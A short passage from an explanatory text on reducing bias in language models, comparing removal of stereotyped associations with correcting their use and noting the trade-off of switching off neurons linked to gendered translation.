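Another approach is to leave a model's associations alone and correct how it uses them. According to Bansal's survey, Caliskan and colleagues, who developed WEAT, favour this approach because they worry that removing associations distorts how a system represents the world, and that prejudice can return through other cues anyway. Bai and colleagues similarly point out that a model with no knowledge of stereotypes might be unable to recognise one.

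You et al. switched the neurons back on after each test, so the tests did not permanently change the models. For a lasting effect, a developer would have to keep some of the neurons off, even when a user needs feminine forms in a translation about a woman.
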